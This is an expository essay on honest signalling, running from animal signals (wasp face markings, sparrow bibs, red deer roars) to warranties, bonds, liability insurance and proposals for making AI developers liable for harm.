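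Their doubts about how signal costs evolve are more serious. The jays learned that lying wasn't worth the effort, but this doesn't explain why natural selection would attach extra costs to a signal when a bird that avoided them would do better. Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) took a more moderate position in *Why are signals reliable?*, published in the same volume of the journal as the criticism. They wrote that signal costs can be necessary for honesty, but not in all circumstances. This fits both experiments. If a constraint makes the cost of signalling the same for honest and dishonest senders, that cost has to be high enough to deter the dishonest ones. Without such a constraint, honest signals needn't cost anything.

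### Attacks on cheats

Some animals advertise their fighting ability with a patch of colour that seems to cost little to grow. Other animals may keep these badges honest by attacking weak individuals that wear a strong one's badge. The cost then falls on cheats, as a later penalty, and a biologist who measured only what it takes to grow the patch would miss it. (Contracts can impose comparable penalties on people and firms.)

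Enquist's 1985 game, in which animals exchange free signals before a fight, shows how this could work. Suppose two animals want a territory worth 10. If they are equally strong and fight, each wins half the time and loses 2 to injuries either way, for an average gain of 3. A weak animal that signals weakness to a strong rival retreats and gets nothing. If it signals strength instead, a weak rival retreats and it gains 10 rather than an average of 3, but a strong rival attacks and it loses 20 to injuries.

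If half of its rivals are strong, a weak animal that bluffs makes an average gain of 3.5 and an average loss of 10, so it does better to be honest. Strong animals lose nothing by signalling. They need no special motive to punish bluffers, because a strong animal that retreated from every rival claiming to be strong would give up territories it could have won. But bluffing becomes the better strategy for weak animals once fewer than about 26% of rivals are strong, so the badge's reliability could differ between populations.

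Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale tested for such attacks in 2004 with female paper wasps, whose black facial markings vary with body size and dominance. They painted some wasps' faces to alter the markings and, to rule out a reaction to the paint itself, painted other wasps without changing their markings. They then put unfamiliar wasps together in pairs. Among the wasps that lost the resulting contests, those with false markings received considerably more aggression from the winner than the controls did.

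This is direct evidence of a cost of cheating, since the experimenters forced some wasps to give a false signal. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, on cooperative fish, argues that such manipulation is necessary and attributes the honesty of the fish's colour signals to punishment by receivers. But evidence that cheats suffer doesn't establish that they lose more than they gain. Biologists would have to estimate how many offspring a wasp loses because of the bites it receives in a staged contest, and compare that with how many it would gain by frightening rivals away with its false markings.

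### The house sparrow's bib

Male house sparrows have a black bib that biologists have long treated as a badge of status. One proposed explanation for its honesty is that other sparrows attack cheats, but there may also be a physiological explanation. Galván, Wakamatsu and colleagues (2014), in *Low-quality birds do not display high-quality signals*, made males grow new bib feathers while giving them a drug that lowers their levels of cysteine and glutathione. Cysteine and glutathione shift pigment production from black eumelanin to reddish pheomelanin, and males with more pheomelanin in their feathers had smaller bibs.

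The drug lowered both substances in all the treated birds, but only high-quality males grew larger bibs than untreated males. Something therefore stopped low-quality males from exaggerating their bibs while the feathers were still growing, before any rival could react to them.

This doesn't rule out punishment as the reason the system evolved. A weak sparrow's body chemistry may explain how it develops a small bib, while attacks explain why selection hasn't favoured weak sparrows whose chemistry lets them grow a large one. Számadó and colleagues complain that biologists often treat these two kinds of explanation as competing. Webster (2018) sets out the condition that, in animals that live in groups, any such cost must affect low-quality animals more than high-quality ones, whether it comes from the body or from rivals.

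The bib may also be a less reliable badge than it seemed. A 2018 meta-analysis led by Alfredo Sánchez-Tójar found only a weak and uncertain relationship between a male's bib size and his dominance. If bib size barely predicts who wins fights, there may be little honest signalling of fighting ability to explain.

### From the laboratory to wild signals

In the Budapest game, the experimenters set both what a lie would cost and what it could bring in, and they decided who was high-quality. In the jay experiment, a light determined whether a bird was high-quality, regardless of how well it could bear the flights. A wild animal's quality affects what costs it can bear, and nobody knows its payoffs in advance. The games can show that players respond to a given set of costs, but not that peacocks or chicks face costs of that kind.

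Field biologists also have difficulty measuring the full cost of cheating when they force an animal to cheat. A painted wasp has a strong wasp's face without having grown it, so the experiment leaves out any cost of growing the markings. A sparrow given a drug that enlarges its bib may suffer from the drug as well as from the bib. Each experiment therefore measures only some of the costs of cheating, and a small measured cost doesn't prove that the full cost is small.

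Both laboratory games also focus on the signal's cost, while wild animals may have other ways to avoid deception. *The handicap principle is an artifact (2015)* argues that cost is only one of several factors that prevent deception, and probably not the most important. Repeated meetings may be another. In the model from *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, low-cost signals between animals whose interests conflict can be stable as long as the animals keep interacting.

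Siberian jays, which live in territorial groups, show how this might work. They call to warn one another of perched predators, but neighbours who intrude on a territory sometimes give the same calls when there is no predator, to get at the food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to wild breeding birds. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their own group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. A false warning may cost a neighbour no more than a true one costs a group member, but the breeders can tell who is calling. The Budapest students played anonymously and changed partners every round, so receivers couldn't judge a signal by who had sent it.

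## Red deer roars and other index signals

A Siberian jay can give a false warning because it can make the same call whether or not a predator is there. Red deer stags roar at their rivals while guarding groups of females in the autumn mating season, but a small stag can't produce every roar that a large one can. The roar is a standard example of an index signal, meaning that a constraint ties the signal to the quality it reveals, in this case size.

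### How a roar reveals size

Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* that two parts of an animal shape its call. The vocal folds in the larynx vibrate and determine the pitch. The sound then travels through the vocal tract, the air passage from the larynx to the mouth and nostrils, which strengthens some frequencies, called formants, by resonance. Pitch and formants are largely independent. If an animal calls in a mixture of helium and oxygen, where sound travels faster, its formants rise but its pitch usually stays the same.

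A longer vocal tract has lower formants. For a uniform tube closed at the larynx and open at the mouth, the formants are

F_i = (2i − 1)c / 4L

Here F_i is the i-th formant, L is the length of the tube and c is the speed of sound in warm, humid air, about 350 metres per second. A 50 cm tube has formants at 175, 525 and 875 Hz, which are 350 Hz apart. In a 55 cm tube they are 318 Hz apart. Real vocal tracts aren't uniform, so researchers usually estimate the average spacing from several formants.

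The formula relates the sound only to the length of the vocal tract. That length indicates body size because a mammal's tract grows in proportion to the rest of its body.

### What stags and hinds listen for

In early research on roaring, Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon argued in 1979 that stags judge a rival's fighting ability by how often he roars, and that a weak stag can't keep up with a strong one. Formants received little attention until 2003, when Reby and McComb's *Anatomical constraints generate honesty* analysed a large collection of roars from a free-ranging population. They found that heavier and older stags had lower minimum formants, and that stags with lower minimum formants had much greater reproductive success. Pitch was higher in young stags than in adults, but among adults it didn't fall with weight.

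Heavy stags differ from light ones in many ways, so these correlations don't show that other deer use the formants. In *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intrasexual agonistic interactions* (2005), Reby, McComb and colleagues tested this by playing stags roars with formants altered to imitate callers of different sizes. When the caller sounded larger, stags paid more attention, roared back more often and lengthened their own vocal tracts further in reply. Females seem to use the same cue. In *Female red deer prefer the roars of larger males*, Charlton, Reby and McComb found that hinds in oestrus preferred roars altered to sound like those of larger stags.

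Nick Davies and Tim Halliday had done a similar experiment with common toads in 1978. A male toad often tries to dislodge another male that is clasping a female, and larger males have deeper croaks. Davies and Halliday silenced the defending males and played recorded croaks through a loudspeaker. Males attacked less often when they heard deep croaks, even if the defender was too small to produce one. They also attacked large defenders less often whichever croak they heard, so the croak wasn't their only evidence.

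The toads' behaviour is easier to interpret than the stags'. A toad that gives up its attack sooner has evidently been deterred, whereas a stag that roars back more might be alarmed or just more interested. In another playback study, Garcia, Wyman and colleagues found that stags reacted less to harsh, noisy roars than to ordinary ones, and suggested that the stags were reluctant to provoke a highly motivated rival. So researchers have taken both stronger and weaker reactions as signs that a stag feels threatened. The experiments show that stags can hear differences between roars, but leave some doubt about what the stags infer from them.

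### From performance to index

In 1985, Enquist distinguished signals that vary because animals differ in what they can perform from signals that vary because animals make different choices. His examples of performance were the croaks of toads and the roars of stags. His model of free signals before a fight was about choice, since weak and strong animals could give either signal equally well.

In the same year Maynard Smith described a "revealing handicap", a costly trait that every male develops but that weak or sick males can't develop fully. He was interpreting W. D. Hamilton and Marlene Zuk's proposal that bright plumage shows females which males are free of parasites. According to Penn and Számadó, Hamilton and Zuk had rejected a handicap interpretation. Maynard Smith later regretted the name, and he and David Harper reclassified such traits as indices. Spence had already used that word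 in 1973 for attributes such as height, which he thought uninteresting because job applicants can't fake them.

In a 1987 paper, Pomiankowski found that the handicap principle worked if the male's trait directly revealed good genes. In Maynard Smith's later terms, that trait was an index, so the result doesn't support the claim that waste makes signals honest.

An index needs no waste because a sender without the quality can't produce the signal, however much it would gain by being believed. Roaring does take energy, but if it took none, small stags could roar more often and their formants would still be no lower. How often a stag roars might not be an index, because a weak stag that never tired could roar as often as a strong one.

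A small stag can still stay silent, but his silence may reveal that he is small. If roaring takes no effort and the largest stags roar, listeners will assume that a silent stag is smaller. The largest of the silent stags then does better by roaring too, then so does the next largest, and so on until only the smallest has nothing to gain. If roaring takes effort, the process stops earlier, and several of the smaller stags may stay silent.

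Grafen objected in 1990 that a revealing handicap isn't really a signal, because the receiver observes the quality directly. The objection seems right for a male who performs a difficult task in front of a female, but it is less convincing for a roar, because a listener can't see the vocal tract and has to infer the stag's size from the sound.

### The stag's movable larynx

A stag's larynx already sits low in his throat, and when he roars he pulls it down further, towards his breastbone. This lengthens his vocal tract and makes him sound larger than he would with his larynx at rest, which seems to make the roar unreliable as an index of size. In an ordinary roar the larynx reaches its lowest point around the middle of the call, but in a harsh roar, according to *Static and dynamic formant scaling conveys body size and aggression*, the stag pulls it down before he starts.

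The table shows why this need not deceive anyone. The lengths are invented, and each stag can extend his vocal tract by 40%.

| Stag | Length at rest | Formant spacing at rest | Length when extended | Formant spacing when extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45 cm | 389 Hz | 63 cm | 278 Hz |
| Medium | 50 cm | 350 Hz | 70 cm | 250 Hz |
| Large | 55 cm | 318 Hz | 77 cm | 227 Hz |

If the small stag alone could lower his larynx, he would sound larger than the other two. The ability would spread, because stags with it would win more contests or mates. Once every stag has it, the small one sounds smallest again. Listeners that expected formants from a resting larynx would overestimate the size of every stag, but selection favours listeners that respond correctly to the roars stags actually make.

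Roars can keep stags ranked by size only if small stags reach the limit of their vocal tract extension sooner than large ones. A small stag would have to lengthen its vocal tract by 32 cm to match a large stag that lengthens its own by only 22 cm. Reby and McComb attribute the honesty of the minimum formants to an anatomical limit on how far the larynx can descend. The larynx can't go past the sternum, and a larger stag has a longer neck.

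Other mammals exaggerate even more. Fallow bucks lengthen their vocal tracts by an average of 52% in each groan, but *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration* reports that their minimum formants are still an accurate cue to size. *Black and white colobus monkey colobus guereza roars as a source* (2006) describes monkeys whose formants imply a vocal tract about 29 cm long, though the real one is only 7 or 8 cm. The larynx doesn't move during these roars, but an air sac beneath the tongue bone inflates and may produce the effect. Formant spacing still predicts the monkeys' body mass.

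*The evolution of acoustic size exaggeration in terrestrial mammals* (Charlton and Reby, 2016) compared formant spacing in the males of 35 species. Among species without special adaptations for lowering their formants, body mass accounted for 79% of the variation in formant spacing. Species with such adaptations had lower formants for their mass, but mass still accounted for 58% of the variation among them. Charlton and Reby suggest that the sternum and other parts of the skeleton limit how far formants can be lowered. Because the comparison is between species, it doesn't show how accurately a stag can rank rivals of his own species, who differ much less in size.

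### Impossible, or only too costly?

If the stag's movable larynx once stayed in place during roaring, evolution later removed that constraint on the voice. Charlton and Reby found that formants were lower than expected for body mass in species where males are much larger than females, which suggests that sexual selection favours large males in those species. Constraints on the voice therefore seem to weaken where males benefit more from sounding large.

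Luke Holman (2012) and Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014) argued that indices are one end of a continuum whose other end is strategic signals, in which an animal adjusts its display to its own quality. Biernaskie and his colleagues added that a constraint may itself evolve because it prevents dishonest signals that would reduce an animal's fitness.

The two-type game shows how that could happen. Suppose a low-quality male gains 10 when females overrate him but loses 12 by producing the signal. Exaggerating leaves him 2 worse off, so selection favours any developmental change that prevents it. A biologist who studied his descendants would find males that couldn't fake the signal and might call it an index, although the constraint exists only because faking used to lose more than it gained. If the loss later fell from 12 to 8, exaggerating would leave a low-quality male 2 better off, and selection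 would favour males with a weaker constraint. The house sparrow's bib might have such a history, if attacks on cheats came before the constraint.

Even the limit set by the sternum may reflect a cost. A stag with a differently built chest might be able to lower his larynx further, but he would presumably breathe or run less well. The only constraint that selection cannot change is the relation between a tube's length and its resonances.

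Penn and Számadó accept that constraints can be adaptive solutions to trade-offs, but deny that this makes indices handicaps. They are right, because an index can evolve to avoid the cost of cheating without requiring honest animals to waste anything.

Penn and Számadó also accuse Nur and Hasson of confusing two kinds of explanation. Nur and Hasson had rejected Clutton-Brock and Albon's view that weak stags are physically unable to roar like strong ones, and argued that roaring reduces weak stags' fitness more. Penn and Számadó reply that weakness and fitness cost explain different things, just as body chemistry and attacks explain different things about the sparrow's bib. But there is also a factual disagreement about whether weak stags can roar like strong ones. If a weak stag could match a strong one's roaring for ten minutes but would then be too exhausted to defend his harem, he could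 cheat at a fitness cost, and his rate of roaring would not be an index. It would be an index if his muscles gave out after one minute.

The continuum matters less to a stag listening to a rival than to a biologist. The stag only needs to know whether his rival can exaggerate his size, regardless of how the constraint arose. A biologist predicting whether the signal will stay honest also has to ask what would happen to a mutant that escaped the constraint. Penn and Számadó recommend calling such signals "putative" indices until someone has demonstrated a constraint.

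### Three questions for a claimed index

A claimed index may be an animal's call, the physical traces of computing or the internal workings of an AI model. In each case, it helps to ask what constraint ties the signal to the quality, how far a sender can stretch that constraint, and which quality the signal reveals.

An index signal works only if each step connecting it to the quality is constrained. Among adult Scottish red deer, neither the length of a stag's vocal folds nor the pitch of his roar is related to body size, even though longer folds vibrate more slowly and larger species have longer ones. Garcia, Charlton and colleagues (2013), in *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency*, played roars with median pitches of 70, 100, 130 and 160 Hz to eight stags in Richmond Park, London. The stags looked towards the loudspeaker in all 32 trials and roared back in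 30, but pitch had no significant effect on their responses. With only eight stags, the experiment could have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one. Even when a signal is a reliable index, receivers may not use it. Garcia and colleagues note that male bullfrogs respond no differently to higher or lower calls, although pitch is strongly related to size in that species.

Stretching makes the signal less reliable only to the extent that it varies between senders. In the table, every stag extends his vocal tract by exactly 40%. If extensions ranged from 35% to 45%, the small stag would reach at most 65 cm and the medium stag at least 67.5 cm, so listeners could still tell them apart. If they ranged from 30% to 50%, the small stag could reach 67.5 cm while the medium stag might reach only 65 cm. Listeners would then sometimes get their order wrong, even though the average extension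 was still 40%. An average like the fallow bucks' 52% therefore doesn't show by itself how reliable the signal is.

It is also easy to misidentify the quality that an index reveals. Formants depend on the length of the vocal tract, which grows much more slowly than weight. If two stags have the same proportions and one is 20% heavier, his vocal tract is only about 6% longer, which would reduce a formant spacing of 250 Hz to 235 Hz. A modest difference in weight may therefore be hard to hear. Formants also distinguish young males from mature ones. Charlton, McComb and Reby, in *Free-ranging red deer hinds show greater attentiveness to roars with formant frequencies*, found that hinds near oestrus paid more attention to roars imitating sub-adult males than to those imitating a large adult. This doesn't establish a preference, because a hind may watch out for a young male for reasons unrelated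 to choosing him as a mate.

In fallow deer the cue also changes with age. *Quality prevails over identity in the sexually selected vocalisations* reports that bucks had lower minimum formants at six and seven years old than at five or eight. The five-year-olds may still have been growing, but the eight-year-olds' skeletons are unlikely to have shrunk. Perhaps they could no longer pull their larynxes down as far. If so, the groan reflects strength as well as size, which may make it more useful to a rival but a less exact measure of size.

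A stag's lowest formants may show accurately that he is large, but neither size nor strength determines whether he will fight. Garcia and colleagues think harsh roars may signal motivation, which, unlike the length of his neck, can change within minutes.

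## Warranties, bonds, insurance and liability

The build of a stag's throat makes his roar reveal his size, but nothing comparable reveals how carefully a company will behave next year. The company can, however, promise to pay if things go wrong. A warranty is such a promise about a product. It costs the seller nothing on the day of the sale and, if the product is reliable, little afterwards, because few units fail.

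*No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000) reviews research on how firms signal quality. It separates signals that a seller pays for upfront, such as advertising and low introductory prices, from signals that cost money only if the seller's claim proves false, such as warranties. The division is imperfect because even a good product sometimes breaks, and an honest seller then has to pay.

### A bond of 50

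Suppose a careful firm fails with probability 1% and a careless one with probability 10%, and being trusted is worth 3 to either. A firm that posts a bond of 50 loses the bond if the firm fails, so the bond costs the careful firm 0.5 on average and the careless firm 5. If customers trust only firms with bonds, the careful firm gains 2.5 by posting one and the careless firm would lose 2, so only the careful firm posts one.

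Any bond between 30 and 300 would have the same effect. Below 30, the careless firm expects to lose less than 3, so it posts the bond too. Above 300, even the careful firm does not post one.

The calculation leaves out the cost of tying up money. If a firm could have earned 5% a year on the 50, a bond held for a year costs it another 2.5, and the careful firm only breaks even. This extra cost is the same for both firms. A bond of 30 would be better for the careful firm, which would then pay 1.8 in all, while the careless one would pay 4.5.

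A bond can also change how a firm behaves. Suppose the careless firm could become careful by spending 2. Ignoring interest again, a bond of 50 would give it reason to do so, because care would cut its expected loss from 5 to 0.5 and leave it 0.5 ahead overall. Kirmani and Rao treat signals as a solution when a seller can't change its quality, and incentives as a solution when it can. Restraint raises both problems, so a device that addresses both is attractive.

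### Firms with too little to lose

Now suppose neither firm can lose more than 20, because that is all it owns. The promise to forfeit 50 costs the careful firm 0.2 on average and the careless firm 2. Both amounts are less than the 3 each firm would gain, so both make the promise and customers learn nothing from it. The careless firm also has no reason to spend 2 on becoming careful, because it would save only 1.8.

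The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He pointed out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his larger example, an electricity company has only $100 million to lose, so it builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

In his model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, to minimise x plus the probability of an accident times the amount the firm would have to pay. The table applies the model to an accident that causes harm of 1,000 and has a probability of 10% / (1 + x).

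| Most the firm can lose | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 40 | 1 | 5% | 51 |
| 250 | 4 | 2% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 |

The firm in the top row takes no care because care would save it too little, not because its character is worse than that of the firm in the bottom row.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law demands. Shavell showed that this gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, since proper care removes the liability entirely. Under strict liability, a firm that can lose 360 would spend 5 on care and expect to pay another 6 in damages, 11 in all. If a court would excuse it for spending 9, it would spend 9 instead. A firm that can lose only 40 still won't, because carelessness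 costs it just 3. The negligence rule also depends on a court being able to tell afterwards how much care the firm took.

A government could bar firms with few assets from dangerous activities. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a rule can help but also shuts out some firms that ought to operate. In the table, a firm that can lose 40 imposes a total cost of 51. If its business is worth 60, society gains from it even though the firm is careless. If the business is worth 30, society loses, but the firm still goes ahead because its own cost is only 3. Shavell proved that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. A firm that meets the minimum has shown that it can pay, but not that it is careful.

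### Does a warranty reveal quality?

In Spence's 1973 model, job applicants reveal their ability through education. In 1977 he applied similar reasoning to warranties in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure, and Producer Liability*. He assumed that many sellers compete, that their production costs depend on quality, and that buyers differ in how much they dislike risk. In equilibrium, better firms offer larger warranties, and buyers who know this can infer quality from the warranty.

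The warranty has to be large enough to outweigh what a bad seller saves by making a worse product. Suppose a machine that fails 1% of the time costs 100 to make, and one that fails 10% of the time costs 94. With a warranty that pays 50, their average total costs are 100.5 and 99, so the seller of the worse machine can match the offer and undercut its rival. With a warranty that pays 100, the costs are 101 and 104, so the seller of the worse machine can no longer match the offer and undercut its rival without losing money.

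In a different model, good and bad sellers offer the same warranty. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a monopolist whose customers deal with it only once, the kind of seller with the most to gain by misleading them.

Grossman began with facts that anyone can check after the sale, such as the number of apples in a box. He assumed that sellers can't lie but can be vague. If a seller says the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. They should also conclude that a seller who makes no claim has an empty box, just as listeners assume the worst about a stag that doesn't roar.

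A breakdown is easier to check than many other qualities. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to a buyer if it works and 40 if it breaks. A full warranty pays the buyer 60 after a breakdown, so the buyer is equally well off either way and will pay 100 without knowing how reliable the machine is. After warranty payments, a seller keeps an average of 99.4 per machine if 1% of its machines fail and 94 if 10% fail.

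Suppose a seller offers no warranty and asks 99, about what a buyer who dislikes risk would pay for a machine with a 1% failure rate. The reliable seller would never make this offer because it would get 0.4 less than before, while the unreliable seller would get 5 more. Buyers can therefore infer that the offer comes from an unreliable seller, and they refuse it. Grossman proved that, as a result, every seller offers the full warranty, whatever its quality.

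The warranty doesn't reveal quality, so in signalling terms the sellers are pooling. It protects the buyer by making quality irrelevant to them. Quality would still matter to a neighbour whose house burns down when the machine explodes, because the neighbour has no warranty.

Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't use warranties more. People buy health insurance, but seldom from their doctors, and they can't buy theft insurance from the firm that sells them a burglar alarm. His model assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but he doubted that misuse by buyers explained why warranties weren't used more, since insurance companies cover many of the same risks.

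### Reputation as collateral

A warranty is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep sellers honest without courts to enforce contracts. In their model, customers can still take their business elsewhere, and every customer immediately learns when a seller cheats.

Even that isn't enough if competition has driven the price down to cost, because the seller then earns no profit on future sales and loses nothing by forfeiting them. Suppose a good product costs 10 to make and a bad one that looks the same costs 6. A seller that cheats makes a one-time gain of 4 per unit. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of 0.20 per unit in every future period is worth 4 today. So a price of 10.20 is just high enough to make honesty as profitable as cheating, as long as the seller can't suddenly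 expand its sales. If a cheat could sell ten times as much before anyone found out, the price would have to be about 13.60.

The extra 0.20 looks like pure profit, so it attracts new firms. They can't compete by cutting the price, because customers know a seller charging less than 10.20 has reason to cheat. Klein and Leffler argued that firms instead spend the profit on things that would be worthless if they lost their customers, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. A firm selling 1,000 units per period would invest 4,000 in such assets, the amount it could gain by cheating. Klein and Leffler compared this investment to collateral.

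A luxurious shopfront resembles Zahavi's handicap, but waste has a limited role in the argument. Firms do best to choose assets that customers enjoy but that have little resale value. Useless display is worthwhile only when customers are unsure of the firm's costs and can't tell how much it would lose by cheating. The display then shows them how much the firm has at stake. Only an honest firm recovers the money through later sales.

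The arrangement fails if everyone knows when the firm will make its last sale. Customers won't pay extra for that sale because they expect the firm to cheat. The firm then has no future premium to protect in the period before, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that the firm can still be honest if the end is certain to come but nobody knows when. The arrangement also weakens if the seller cares little about the future. With an interest rate of 50%, the price would have to be 12 to keep the seller honest.

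### Do better products carry longer warranties?

The evidence on whether warranties accurately signal product reliability is mixed. *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?* (Wiener, 1985) found that warranty terms tracked *Consumer Reports* reliability ratings for several classes of goods. A 1988 study by Kelley found a similar relationship. Earlier work by Bryant and Gerner and by George Priest did not find that warranties were accurate signals.

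Neither result settles which theory is right. If every seller offered a full warranty, as Grossman predicts, warranties would protect buyers perfectly but would not vary with quality. Where longer warranties do go with better products, the warranty may have caused the quality, since a firm that must pay for repairs has a reason to build products that don't break.

*Warranty Signalling and Reputation* models competition between a new product and an established one whose reliability buyers know better. The new product may have the longer warranty despite being less reliable, because its maker has to do more to convince buyers of its quality. Comparing warranties across brands would then mislead buyers who didn't also consider each brand's history.

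In *A Consumer-Side Experimental Examination of Signaling Theory*, Boulding and Kirmani (1993) varied a warranty's length and scope and the conditions for signalling, and found that people's judgements of quality broadly fitted signalling theory. According to Kirmani and Rao, a better warranty worked as a signal only for reputable firms. This makes sense if buyers treat the firm's reputation as the real bond, since even a generous warranty costs a firm nothing if the firm vanishes before it has to pay.

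*A reexamination of the "lemons" market* cites evidence that, outside the laboratory, consumers rarely read and compare warranties before they buy. Many don't claim afterwards either. Golding, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* whether warranties could still signal quality in that case. In the bond example, suppose the 50 goes to the customer, but only one customer in five claims it. The expected cost falls to 0.1 for the careful firm and 1 for the careless one, so both make the promise. At least 60% of customers would have to claim to deter the careless firm. A firm that makes claiming tedious can therefore offer a generous warranty at little cost.

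Warranties also exist for reasons that have nothing to do with signalling:

- Buyers dislike risk more than large firms do, so a warranty can be a sensible way to share it even if both sides know exactly how reliable the product is.
- Sellers can use different levels of cover to charge different customers different prices. Grossman mentions this possibility, but thought that firms probably had better ways of doing it, such as random price cuts.
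- Shops earn money from extended service contracts. *Crossed signals*, a field study of appliances and consumer electronics, concluded that independent retailers tend to promote brands with shorter manufacturers' warranties, because customers are then more likely to buy the extra cover.

Kirmani and Rao observe that generous warranties attract buyers who treat products carelessly, or who copy a disc and return it as faulty. If enough buyers do this, even the maker of a good product can't afford to offer a generous warranty, and warranties no longer distinguish one firm from another.

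*The Paradox of a Warranty* applies the handicap principle to warranties, arguing that only a very confident seller would dare to offer none. It reports two studies in which products without a warranty received more favourable evaluations than products with a longer one. This may be how buyers sometimes think, but as a guide to quality the argument gets the costs backwards. Dropping a warranty that pays 50 saves the careful firm 0.5 and the careless firm 5, so careless sellers have the most to gain from offering none.

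### What insurance adds and what it removes

Insurance can help a careful firm that is too small to post a convincing bond. The careful firm with assets of 20 can't stake 50, but an insurer can. If the insurer can tell the firms apart, it will charge the careful one about 0.5 for cover of 50 and the careless one about 5, and only the careful firm will find the cover worth buying. Customers can then rely on the insurer's judgment instead of inspecting the firm themselves, because the insurer will lose money if it has misjudged the firm.

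If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones and half of all firms are careful, it has to charge everyone 2.75. Both kinds of firm still gain 0.25 by buying cover, as long as customers trust every insured firm. Customers then can't tell from the premium whether a particular firm is careful. A careless firm that could become careful by spending 2 has no reason to, since the insurer pays for its failures and charges it the same premium either way.

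Shavell's 2005 paper illustrates both effects with figures. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm faces an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. When the insurer can observe care, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, whereas an uninsured person would save $100 in expected liability. When the insurer can't observe care, taking care doesn't lower the premium, and the cover reduces what the person stands to lose. Paying the premium reduces it too, since a $10,000 premium leaves the person with only $90,000 to lose.

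Compulsory insurance is better than a minimum-asset rule if insurers can see how careful their customers are, and may be worse if they can't. When insurance is voluntary, the firms that most need it tend not to buy it. As Shavell noted in 1986, if a person with $30,000 bought cover for a liability of $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that someone else would otherwise bear.

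### What AI developers have promised to pay

Copyright indemnities are the closest thing to a warranty that large AI developers have offered. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any settlement or judgment, provided the customers had used the product's built-in content filters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises to business customers within a few months.

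Under a copyright indemnity, the developer pays when a customer loses or settles a lawsuit, which is easy to verify. A developer whose model often reproduces protected text should expect to pay more than one whose model seldom does, so the indemnity has some value as a signal about copying. But much of the risk comes from unsettled law. If a court rules against a practice that every developer follows, careful developers have to pay as well as careless ones. A small developer may also be unable to honour a large indemnity.

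An indemnity of this kind is very weak evidence of a developer's restraint. A developer could filter copyrighted text scrupulously and still release a dangerous model to stay ahead of a rival. The indemnity also protects customers, who chose to use the product, but not the strangers whom a dangerous model might harm. A promise to compensate those strangers without making them prove negligence would be a more relevant signal. The developer would pay only after harm occurred, so a careless developer would expect to pay more, up to the limit of its assets.

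By Grossman's reasoning, careful developers should be eager to make such a promise, and customers or regulators should be suspicious of developers who don't. The argument is weaker here than for machines that break down, because it may be hard to establish which model caused a given harm, and because strangers can't pay the developer more for protection. A careful developer could decline to make the promise for either reason, so its absence isn't good evidence of carelessness.

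### AI insurance and its exclusions

Companies sell AI insurance, mainly to businesses that build or use AI products rather than to the developers of the most powerful models. In 2025 Armilla, a Toronto company, began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out if an AI tool performs much worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

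In both cases the insurer pays after a loss that the policy defines. A careless business is worse off only if the assessment detects its carelessness and the insurer raises the premium or refuses cover. Shavell's model requires an insurer that can observe care, and here the insurer observes it through the standard. If the audit measures the wrong things, the insurer is again left charging everyone 2.75. An insurer that also sells the audits has a reason to get them right, because it pays the claims that result from its mistakes, but it may take years of claims to discover what it missed.

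Other insurers have tried to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business with such an exclusion has to pay for its own AI losses, so it still has a reason to be careful, but there is no premium from which it or anyone else can judge the risk.

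An insurer may exclude losses caused by an AI model, even if its developer has been extremely careful, because a single flaw could harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a loss of 50 in a given year. If the losses are independent, it pays out about 500 a year and rarely more than 1,000. If all the customers use the same model and would all be harmed by the same flaw, the average is still 500, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 50,000 in the other.

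### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made the best-known proposal for using liability to reduce the largest risks from AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should hold developers strictly liable for certain harms, that the law should require developers to carry insurance, and that courts should award punitive damages in smaller accidents to account for disasters that no developer could pay for.

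Suppose a release has one chance in a thousand of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and one in a million of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10,000 from the accident and $1 million from the catastrophe. If the developer could pay for the accident but for almost none of the catastrophe, ordinary liability would make it pay for only about 1% of the expected harm. To make up the difference, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the accident happened. The developer would pay while it still existed, and a developer ten times as likely to have accidents would expect to pay ten times as much.

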